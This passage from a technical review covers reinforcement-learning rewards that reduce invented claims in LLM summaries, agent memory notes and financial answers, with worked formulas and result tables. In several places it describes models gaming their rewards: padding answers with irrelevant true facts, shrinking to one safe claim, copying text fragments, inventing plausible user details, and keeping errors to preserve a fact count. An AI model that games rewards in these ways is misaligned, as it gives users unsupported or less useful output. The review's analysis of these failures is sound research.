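The version with precision and relevance produced the paper's main result, a fall of 23.1 percentage points in the share of unsupported claims. Its reward has no detail term, yet its answers contained 23% more correct claims than the original model's. Even precision alone made the answers more detailed, perhaps because of the extra 1 in the denominator. The reward for precision and detail gave the highest precision of all, but it made the answers less relevant, because the model achieved that precision partly by adding general facts that had little to do with the question.

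Training with DPO on pairs chosen for precision reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred the resulting answers only 37.8% of the time. All these figures come from automatic judges. Chen and colleagues considered human checking too expensive, at an estimated $4 per answer.

### A checklist of what to cover

Counting correct claims rewards any true statement, even one irrelevant to the question. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, instead count facts from a list made for each question. To make the list, the untrained model answers the question eight times, a program splits the answers into claims, and a second model checks the claims against Wikipedia. The list contains the supported claims, without duplicates and trivia.

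During training, another model marks each item on the list as matched, contradicted or missing in the new answer. Recall is the share of all items that the answer matches. Checklist precision is the number of matched items divided by the number that are either matched or contradicted. Text that matches no item on the list raises neither score. If an answer matches six of ten items, contradicts one and omits three, its recall is 0.60 and its checklist precision is 6/7, or about 0.86.

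An invented claim about something outside the list affects neither score. A third reward, truthfulness, covers such claims. A small model estimates how likely each claim in the answer is to be true, and the reward is the average of these estimates. Li, Wang and colleagues tried different reward weights with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the table, recall compares the number of supported claims with a target of 32.

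| Reward | Precision | Recall | Preferred to the untrained model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.435 | 0.661 | |
| Checklist recall and precision | 0.424 | 0.678 | 95.0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.724 | 0.369 | 36.8 |
| All three | 0.552 | 0.681 | 94.6 |

When rewarded for truthfulness alone, the model said much less, as one might fear with a precision reward. This differs from the results of Chen and colleagues, probably in part because a plain average gives the maximum score to a response with a single safe claim. The combined reward improved precision by 12 points without reducing recall. The high preference rates are less impressive than they look, because the untrained model had never learned to follow instructions.

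For a summary, a list of what to cover can come from the source. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) have a language model list the topics of each source document and of the summary. They reward the summary for how well its topics match those of the sources, in both directions. In early trials, summaries grew to as much as five times the intended length, so the researchers added a reward for staying near that length. Matching topics does not ensure that the summary's claims agree with the sources. For example, "The council approved a second crossing" has much the same topics as an article that reports the opposite.

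### World knowledge or the supplied document?

Chen and colleagues and Li, Wang and colleagues both check whether claims are true, using the web or Wikipedia as evidence. Applied to summaries, their rewards would favour adding true facts that are missing from the source and penalise repeating the source's mistakes. The formulas could still be used for summaries, but the evidence would have to be the source instead of search results.

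A model trained only for truth may even learn to rely on its memory instead of the document it is given. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, used a method called CANOE to train models to follow the document. They took facts from the database Wikidata and had GPT-4o write a passage and a question about each, producing 10,000 questions. Some require several steps of reasoning or include irrelevant passages. In others, the passage contradicts common knowledge, so that if it says Super Mario originated in France, the correct answer is France.

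The model reasons, then writes a long answer in full sentences and a short one of a few words. It earns one point if the short answer exactly matches the expected one and another for the right format. It earns a third if it can still find the short answer when the long answer replaces the passage. Without this part of the method, GRPO taught the model to copy fragments of text even when the task called for full sentences. The quality score GPT-4o gave on three longer tasks, including XSum, then fell from 64.3 to 23.5, but with the full method it rose to 79.7.

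CANOE improved summaries even though its training data contains none. The table gives the share of XSum summaries in which MiniCheck found no unsupported statements.

| Model | Fully supported (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 64.2 |
| The same, imitating the synthetic answers | 62.2 |
| The same, with preference training on XSum articles | 70.3 |
| The same, with CANOE | 74.4 |
| GPT-4o | 80.7 |

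MiniCheck was not part of the reward, so this is better evidence than a rise in the score that training optimised. GPT-4o's quality score for the XSum summaries also rose, from 70.9 to 85.8, which makes it unlikely that the model merely copied. The questions with false passages contributed to the gain. When Si, Zhao and colleagues replaced them with ordinary ones, the share of supported outputs on the longer tasks fell from 74.6% to 69.7%. One remaining weakness is that a long answer that gives the right country but adds an invented year still earns the third point of the reward, because nothing checks the year.

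Rewarding only correct answers can also make a model's reasoning less faithful to a document. In *GRACE* (2026), such a reward improved the answers of a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, but the faithfulness of its reasoning steps fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for each step's faithfulness improved both the answers and the faithfulness. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* likewise proposes checking each step against the given evidence, and uses the results to adjust the advantage of individual tokens so that a correct final answer doesn't reinforce a false step.

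### Notes that an agent writes for itself

An AI agent working on a long task accumulates more text than is practical to reread. A common solution is to replace the older text with a summary and have the agent continue from that. An invented detail in such a summary can do more harm than one in a news summary, because the agent acts on it and no longer has the original to check it against.

Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) argue in *MaxIM* that rewarding the summariser only for the agent's success allows it to invent details. Suppose a user asks an assistant for a marathon training plan, and most people who ask this also want to lose weight. A summary that adds "wants to lose weight" will often help the assistant predict what the user wants, so it gains reward on average, even though the user never said it.

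Their method, MaxIM, adds two rewards each time the summariser updates its notes. A separate language model, the critic, supplies the probabilities $q$:

$$r_{\text{use}} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\log\frac{q(Y \mid z)}{q(Y)} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{ground}} = \frac{1}{|z|}\log\frac{q(z \mid h)}{q(z)}$$

Here $z$ is the new summary, $h$ is the previous summary together with the latest exchange or passage, and $Y$ is what the agent will need later, such as the answer to a question. The bars denote length in tokens. The first reward is high if the summary makes $Y$ easier to predict. The second is high if the summary is much more probable given $h$ than without it.

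Suppose a supported claim has an average log-probability per token of −1 with $h$ and −3 without it, so it scores 2. An invented claim might have −3 in both cases and score 0. Adding this invented claim to a summary that contains only the supported one lowers the second reward from 2 to 1 if the two claims are equally long. However, $h$ includes the previous summary, so an error already in the notes counts as support for repeating it.

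Jeong and colleagues tested the method with Gemini 2.5 Flash on two tasks. In the first, the model read scientific papers in pieces of 500 tokens, kept notes of at most 500 tokens, and then answered multiple-choice questions from the notes alone. Each wrong answer lowered the score by a third of a point. In the second, it kept notes on a simulated user for an assistant that otherwise saw only the most recent exchange. GPT-4.1 split the final notes into claims and compared the claims with the source.

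| Training reward | Papers: question score | Papers: contradicted claims (%) | Dialogues: contradicted claims (%) | Dialogues: supported claims per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 31.3 | 0.50 | 11.04 | 18.7 |
| Task | 54.4 | 0.65 | 7.04 | 23.1 |
| Task and usefulness | 51.5 | 0.56 | 6.48 | 22.0 |
| Usefulness and grounding | 50.3 | 0.78 | 10.53 | 20.5 |
| All three | 66.4 | 1.06 | 4.27 | 40.3 |

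The full method clearly gave the most useful notes on the papers, but the evidence that it prevents invented claims is weaker. On dialogues, adding the grounding reward lowered the share of contradicted claims from 6.48% to 4.27%. The notes also contained far more claims, however, so the number of contradicted claims per summary rose from about 1.6 to 1.9, by a rough calculation from the averages. On the papers, the full method had the highest share of contradicted claims in the table, although the share was small for every method.

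These figures also don't show the predicted harm from rewarding usefulness alone, since the task reward reduced contradictions in the dialogues from 11% to 7%. The notes could still mislead the assistant. GPT-4.1 rated the simulated users' satisfaction at 8.58 out of 10 when the assistant had no notes. The rating was 0.30 lower with notes from the task-trained model and 0.05 higher with notes from MaxIM.

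Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, leave the later task out of training and reward a summary for how well another model can reconstruct the original from it. Training repeats these steps:

1. The summariser, a Qwen model with two billion parameters, condenses the older part of an agent's history.
2. A program divides that history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them at random.
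3. A larger model, which stays unchanged, reads the summary and the visible blocks and writes out what it thinks the hidden ones contained.
4. A third model judges each reconstructed block for recall (how much of the original it recovers) and precision (how much of the reconstruction the original supports).

The reward is the average of recall plus precision, minus a penalty for length:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i + p_i) - \lambda\,\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}$$

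where $n$ is the number of hidden blocks, $r_i$ and $p_i$ are the recall and precision for block $i$, $|S|$ is the length of the summary, $L_{\max}$ the maximum length, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. With an average recall of 0.6, an average precision of 0.8 and a summary of half the maximum length, the reward is $1.4 - 0.05 = 1.35$. GRPO compares eight summaries of each history. The summariser can't tell which blocks the program will hide, so it has to cover them all.

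Jeong and colleagues had considered reconstruction for MaxIM but rejected it because adding an invented sentence to true ones need not make the original harder to reconstruct. SumOne's precision term partly addresses this problem. If a summary says a software test failed when it passed, the reconstruction will probably repeat the error and lose precision. But if the reconstructing model omits an invented detail, the only penalty is for the summary's extra length.

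The table shows how an agent performed with different kinds of memory. The tasks were web research, repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) and answering questions about long conversation histories (LongMemEval-S). Costs are in dollars per task.

| Memory | Research: F1 | Research: cost | Software: share solved | Software: cost | Past conversations: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.52 | 0.170 | 0.63 | 0.286 | 0.77 |
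| Agent's own summaries | 0.44 | 0.044 | 0.56 | 0.082 | |
| Small model, untrained | 0.29 | 0.031 | 0.51 | 0.073 | 0.43 |
| Small model, judge scores the summary directly | 0.41 | | 0.54 | | 0.36 |
| SumOne | 0.48 | 0.038 | 0.59 | 0.071 | 0.47 |

SumOne cut costs by more than three-quarters on research and by about as much on software, while scores fell by 0.04 on each. It also did better than the same model trained on a judge's direct assessment of the summary, which suggests that the judge gives a more useful signal when it has specific text to compare. On past conversations, however, the agent scored only 0.47 when working from summaries, compared with 0.77 without them.

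Zhang, Li and colleagues did not count unsupported claims in the summaries, and success on later tasks is a poor substitute for counting them. In the MaxIM experiments, the notes that led to the best answers about scientific papers had about twice the share of contradicted claims as the untrained model's notes.

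## Financial text: figures, dates and a reward for verified facts

A financial summary can be wrong even if every number in it comes from the source. Take this invented announcement:

> Norvale's revenue was $412 million in the second quarter of 2025, up from $380 million a year earlier. Earnings per share were $0.95, or $1.20 on an adjusted basis. Norvale expects revenue of $1.7 billion for the full year. Its rival Castor had second-quarter revenue of $650 million.

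Adjusted earnings leave out items that the company considers exceptional, such as the cost of closing a factory. Each of these summaries uses a number from the announcement wrongly:

| Summary | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Norvale's revenue was $380 million in the second quarter of 2025. | The period |
| Norvale's revenue was $412 billion in the second quarter of 2025. | The unit |
| Norvale's revenue was $650 million in the second quarter of 2025. | The company |
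| Norvale's earnings per share were $1.20. | The measure |
| Norvale's revenue for 2025 was $1.7 billion. | A forecast becomes a result |

Language models make such errors in practice. *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification* (Yin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows an answer about the Chinese distiller Kweichow Moutai that gives the right earnings per share, 70.86 yuan, but dates them to 15 May 2025 instead of 31 March. *LAVA* (2026), a paper on auditing financial documents, describes a system that filled in a missing start date with the date of a payment.

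Some summaries also give plainly wrong amounts, which a checker that covers only names or relations will miss. *CHI* (2026) gives the example of a summary that names the right buyer and deal but puts the deal's value at $4.2 billion instead of $2.8 billion. It therefore proposes an index that covers names, relations and quantities.

### Summaries of earnings calls

Listed companies present their results to investors in earnings calls, and news agencies summarise the main figures. *ECTSum* (Mukherjee, Bohra and colleagues, 2022) pairs the transcripts of 2,425 such calls with bullet points from Reuters. The transcripts average about 2,900 words and the summaries about 50. A typical bullet point compares Apple's quarterly iPhone revenue of $50.57 billion with $47.94 billion a year earlier. Mukherjee and colleagues removed the analysts' forecasts that some Reuters articles contained, because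 these are not part of the calls. Their reference summaries should therefore have fewer unsupported facts than those in XSum.

To measure numerical accuracy, they calculated the share of numbers in a summary that occur anywhere in the transcript. BART scored 0.59 and T5 0.80, so many of the numbers these models wrote were not in the transcript. But a high score is weak evidence of accuracy. At least four of the five faulty Norvale summaries would score 1.00, because all their numbers occur in the announcement.

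Mukherjee and colleagues' own system reduced invented numbers without a special reward. It selects important sentences from the transcript and replaces their numbers with placeholders. A T5 model then rewrites the sentences as bullet points, and a program puts the original numbers back. This raised the score to 0.92. Ten financial analysts at Goldman Sachs compared the system's summaries of 75 calls with those of LED, a model designed for long documents. They judged the new system's summary more accurate in 60% of cases and LED's in 24%.

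Placeholders help prevent errors in a number but not in the words around it. In one published summary, the system left out "adjusted" before "earnings per share". A later model for the same dataset, described in *Instruction-Guided Bullet Point Summarization of Long Financial Earnings Call Transcripts* (2024), sometimes produced the right figure but assigned it to the wrong financial topic.

### Four kinds of wrong number

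Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, studied summaries of a much longer text, the section of a US company's annual report in which management discusses the results. This section averages about 17,000 words and contains many tables. Three language models of the time summarized 20 reports, and one of the researchers checked the numbers in the summaries. The table shows the percentage of numbers that were wrong.

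| Error | Example | Claude 2.0 | Claude 2.1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated number | A net income of $39 million that has no source | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Wrong arithmetic | Loans of $300 million and $250 million become $600 million | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Wrong rounding | A figure is slightly off after rounding | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Wrong context | A profit of $75 million becomes a debt of $75 million | 2.4 | 1.6 | 3.3 |

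The most common error for every model was using a number from the report in the wrong context. The percentages imply that the researcher checked about 120 numbers for GPT-4 and 250 for each Claude model. GPT-4's 3.3% is therefore only four errors, too few to compare the models. One published example of a wrong context appears to be correct, because the summary put subscriptions at 89% of revenue in 2018 and the report gives 89% for both 2018 and 2017.

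Error rates per number also make the summaries look more reliable than they are. Claude 2.1 got only 4% of its numbers wrong, but that was ten errors in 20 summaries.

### Recent tests of models and checkers

Language models have improved greatly since then, but calculations remained a weakness in 2025. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) hid single figures in the annual reports of large US companies and had models restore them from the reports' tables and the neighbouring sentences. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well overall, but still made errors on 10% to 20% of the figures that required several steps of calculation. Such figures are fairly rare. Of 300 figures that experts classified in a pilot study, 212 came straight from a table cell, and only eight required a calculation with three or more measures or several steps.

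A checker has the most trouble with figures that are nearly right. *FinGround* (2026) describes a claim-based checker for financial text that caught only 71% of 50 invented figures within 5% of the true value. Setting a numerical tolerance caught 89% of such figures but raised the false alarm rate by 8 percentage points. Missing dates caused about a fifth of the errors the checker overlooked. For example, a summary that states only that revenue was $412 million doesn't specify which quarter to check.

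Language models can also raise too many false alarms. In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) asked them whether companies' financial statements were internally consistent. The prompt listed relationships to check, such as the rule that assets must equal liabilities plus equity. In nine of 14 complete test runs, the model reported errors in 95% to 100% of the 43 sets of statements that had none. One run raised no false alarms and found every planted error, but it found only 79% of the errors when Panda rounded the figures realistically. Checking a summary against its source is a different task, but the results show why developers should also test a verifier on correct material.

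Another approach is to generate several outputs and look for disagreement between them. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tried this at the bank BNY with synthetic financial texts about entities that are easy to confuse. They sampled ten answers to each prompt and grouped them by meaning. In 99% of the cases with a hallucination, all ten answers fell into one group, so there was no disagreement to detect.

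This doesn't necessarily mean that the model repeated the same error ten times. The method groups answers by their overall similarity, and two paragraphs that differ in a single figure are very similar. A more graded measure of similarity did better for GPT-5.4, scoring 0.75 against 0.49 for the grouping method, where 0.5 is chance level.

### How financial training led a model to invent amounts

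One might expect a model trained on financial text to handle figures better. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, found the opposite. They compared three versions of Mistral 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters:

- **Original:** the model as released, already trained to follow instructions.
- **Financial language:** the same model after training on 1,000 synthetic examples of financial summaries, key points and risk factors.
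- **Language and arithmetic:** a version that also learned from 500 questions and answers about finance and 2,000 calculation tasks.

Each version summarised 240 short inputs, 160 synthetic and 80 from real annual reports. Half of the inputs contained currency amounts. The other half did not, though some contained percentages. A program then flagged any summary containing a currency amount that was not in the input. The table shows the percentage of summaries flagged.

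| Input | Number of inputs | Original | Financial language | Language and arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, without amounts | 80 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Real, without amounts | 40 | 2.5 | 90 | 70 |
| Synthetic, with amounts | 80 | 0 | 58.8 | 95 |
| Real, with amounts | 40 | 35 | 90 | 85 |
| All | 240 | 5.4 | 82.5 | 90.8 |

The paper's abstract gives 98% for the last version, but the detailed counts support 90.8%. The original model's true rate is close to zero, because nearly all of its flagged summaries had copied amounts correctly from real reports in a format that the program handled incorrectly. Two people checked a sample of the outputs to test the program. It missed one of the 88 summaries that both judged to contain an invented amount, and wrongly flagged seven of the 54 that they judged to contain none. The original model produced six of those seven.

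The trained models repeated the same few figures regardless of the input. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the summaries by the model trained on financial language, and "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of those by the model with arithmetic training. One input, from Nvidia's annual report, gave a 142% rise in data centre revenue but no amounts. The original model repeated the 142%. The model trained on financial language instead reported company revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13%, an operating cash flow of USD 1038 million and a decline in operating income. Nvidia's data centre revenue alone was about $115 billion that year.

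Li and Liu did not trace these figures to particular training examples. The synthetic summaries are a likely source, because 1,000 examples with a similar structure could train a model to include revenue, growth and cash flow in every summary. Models trained on XSum learned to add names and years in much the same way. If this explanation is right, the result applies mainly to similarly narrow training sets, and more varied examples might do less harm.

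### Did arithmetic training make it worse?

Arithmetic skill can't prevent this kind of error, because there is nothing to calculate when the input contains no amounts. Li and Liu also conclude that arithmetic training makes invented amounts more common, but the evidence for this is weaker. The rise from 82.5% to 90.8% came entirely from the synthetic inputs. On the 80 excerpts from real reports, the number of summaries with invented amounts fell from 72 to 62. The third version was also trained on questions and answers about finance, so the arithmetic training wasn't the only difference.

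The version with arithmetic training had also trained on more examples, 3,500 instead of 1,000. To test whether this mattered, Li and Liu trained a fourth version on 3,500 examples of financial language alone. Invented amounts appeared in 64.6% of its summaries, 26 percentage points lower than for the version with arithmetic training. Li and Liu conclude that the type of data, not the quantity, caused the increase in invented amounts.

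However, on all 27 synthetic inputs that they inspected, the fourth version repeated one sentence pattern until it reached the length limit. Such a summary has little room for invented amounts, so 64.6% is probably too low, and the 26-point gap overstates the effect of the added data.

The main finding doesn't depend on this comparison. Training on financial language alone caused a model that had invented almost no amounts to invent them in most of its summaries. But Li and Liu tested only one small model from 2023 on 240 inputs, and they acknowledge that larger models might behave differently.

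They did not use reinforcement learning but suggest it as a possible remedy, with a penalty for unsupported amounts and a reward for leaving amounts out when the input has none. They also warn that optimising such a reward too strongly could cause new faults. One obvious fault would be summaries without any figures.

### How much reinforcement learning exists for financial summaries

Very few studies have applied reinforcement learning to financial summaries, and the early ones rewarded word overlap. In *Joint abstractive and extractive method for long financial document summarization*, Zmandar, Singh and colleagues (2021) used it to train two networks together for a high ROUGE score, one that selects sentences from an annual report and one that paraphrases them. They entered the system in a shared task on company reports. Mukherjee and colleagues criticised the task's dataset because its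 reference summaries are narrative passages copied from the reports, without the sections that contain the key figures. A ROUGE reward based on such references is a poor measure of whether a summary's figures are correct.

No published study seems to train a model to summarise single financial documents with a reward for factual consistency. Recent systems use other methods. *Enhancing Business Analytics through Hybrid Summarization of Financial Reports* (Rehman, 2026) used ordinary supervised training on the ECTSum references for BART, PEGASUS and LED. Only about three-quarters of the names and other entities in BART's summaries also occurred in the transcripts. *Jetsons at the FinNLP-2025* (Rallabandi, Kohli and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o write investment reports from earnings calls, review the figures in its drafts and then revise the drafts.

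The closest match is RLFKV (reinforcement learning with fine-grained knowledge verification), a method by Yin and colleagues at Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay. It trains a model to answer users' questions by describing financial data from retrieved documents. This is similar to summarisation, but the question determines what the answer should cover, and the data may come from several documents.

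### A reward for facts with four parts

RLFKV represents each financial fact as an entity, a metric, a value and a date. The first sentence about Norvale contains two such facts:

- (Norvale, revenue, $412 million, second quarter of 2025)
- (Norvale, revenue, $380 million, second quarter of 2024)

If any of the four parts is wrong, so is the fact. This makes the right number with the wrong date an error, although the number does occur in the source. Training works as follows:

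1. The model writes eight answers to a question, using the retrieved documents.
2. A larger language model, Qwen3-32B, splits each answer into facts with four parts. Its prompt includes a list of common financial metrics.
3. The same larger model compares each fact with the documents and marks it as supported or unsupported.
4. A program turns the verdicts into a reward for each answer, and GRPO uses these rewards to update the model.

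The reward has two parts. If $n$ is the number of unsupported facts in an answer, $k$ the number of all its facts, and $k_0$ the number of facts in the original model's answer, they are

$$r_{\text{faith}} = e^{-\eta \min(n,\gamma)} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{info}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k \ge k_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each unsupported fact, up to a maximum of $\gamma$, lowers the first part of the reward at a rate set by $\eta$. The second part discourages the model from avoiding errors by writing less, a problem that also led other researchers to reward detail in long answers. The final reward is the average of the two parts.

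The next table applies the formula to four invented answers about Norvale. Yin and colleagues don't give their values for $\eta$ and $\gamma$, so the example assumes $\eta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 4$. It also assumes the original model's answer contained four facts. The last column shows the advantages the four answers would have if they formed a GRPO group.

| Answer | Facts | Unsupported | $r_{\text{faith}}$ | $r_{\text{info}}$ | Reward | Advantage |
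|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: five correct facts | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | +1.43 |
| B: the same, but with one wrong date | 5 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.80 | +0.43 |
| C: only two facts, both correct | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | −1.10 |
| D: five facts, all with wrong dates | 5 | 5 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.57 | −0.76 |

Answer D is completely wrong but scores higher than answer C, which is short and correct. This ranking doesn't depend on the assumed values. An answer with enough facts always scores above 0.5, because $r_{\text{faith}}$ never reaches zero, and an answer with too few facts never scores more than 0.5.

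The rule can also discourage the model from deleting an error. Suppose the original answer has four facts, one of them wrong. If the model keeps the error, the reward is 0.80. If it deletes the wrong fact and changes nothing else, the reward drops to 0.50. To raise its reward, the model has to correct the fact or replace it with another. Counting only supported facts in both $k$ and $k_0$ would avoid this problem, because deleting an error would then not lower the reward.

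### Counting errors or failing the whole answer

Yin and colleagues compared their graded faithfulness reward with an all-or-nothing version, which gives 1 to an answer without errors and 0 to any other. Models trained with the graded reward had higher faithfulness scores and trained more stably, with the reward levelling off within 2,000 steps.

A possible reason is that GRPO compares answers within a group. Suppose an answer contains 12 facts and each has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. Only about 7% of answers will be free of errors ($0.8^{12} \approx 0.07$), and in about 57% of groups all eight answers will contain at least one. If the reward is all-or-nothing, every answer in such a group gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from it. A reward that counts errors can still be higher for an answer with one error than for an answer with three.

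Even with the graded reward, the wrong date in answer B receives the same positive advantage as the four correct facts, although the larger model's verdicts show which fact is wrong.

### Results

Yin and colleagues trained two models with eight billion parameters each, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, on 4,000 examples and tested them on two datasets. FDD has 1,461 examples about stocks, and FDD-ANT has 2,000 from Ant Group's own business, which also cover funds and economic indicators. GPT-4o gave each answer 100 points if fully correct, 60 if partly correct and 0 if it contained significant errors. It also counted the facts in each answer.

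| Model and reward | FDD: faithfulness | FDD: facts | FDD-ANT: faithfulness | FDD-ANT: facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, before training | 86.5 | 13.4 | 90.2 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3, faithfulness only | 89.0 | 12.0 | 91.9 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3, both rewards | 89.5 | 13.5 | 93.3 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1, before training | 80.0 | 11.4 | 80.5 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1, faithfulness only | 83.2 | 10.3 | 81.4 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.1, both rewards | 83.6 | 11.7 | 82.1 | 8.1 |

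Faithfulness improves modestly, by about 3 points for Qwen3 and 2 to 4 for Llama. A 3-point gain could come from 7.5% of the answers improving from partly to fully correct.

Without the informativeness reward, answers had 1.1 to 1.5 fewer facts. On FDD, they also had fewer facts than before training, as one would expect if the model was avoiding errors by writing less. On FDD-ANT, however, answers gained facts even without this reward. Adding the reward didn't reduce faithfulness on either dataset, so there is no sign that the models padded their answers with false facts, which the formula would allow.

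Qwen3-32B verified the facts for the reward during training, and GPT-4o scored the answers afterwards. Yin and colleagues report no human ratings. Although GPT-4o was not part of the reward, the two models may share weaknesses, for example with figures that are nearly right. Qwen3-32B also belongs to the same family as one of the trained models, so it may miss some of the errors that Qwen3 tends to make.

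Claims without a value, such as "debt remained stable" or "revenue rose because of strong demand", also don't fit the four-part format well, so the reward probably checks them less reliably or not at all. In Li and Liu's experiment, the model with arithmetic training sometimes invented such claims, for example that a company had kept its net debt stable.

Most of the errors that remained after training concerned time. Yin and colleagues classified the errors on FDD-ANT:

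| Remaining error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| A date in the documents is missing from the answer | 55% |
| A date is wrong, often after converting a company's financial year to calendar dates | 28% |
| A number is wrong, mostly because of rounding | 17% |

Missing dates are the largest group, which is surprising because the method treats a fact without a date as invalid. Possibly the verifier fills in the date itself. It is a language model that has to produce a fact with four parts, so if an answer states only that Norvale's revenue was $412 million, the model may take the date from the rest of the answer or guess it. The completed fact then matches the documents, and the answer loses no reward for omitting the date.
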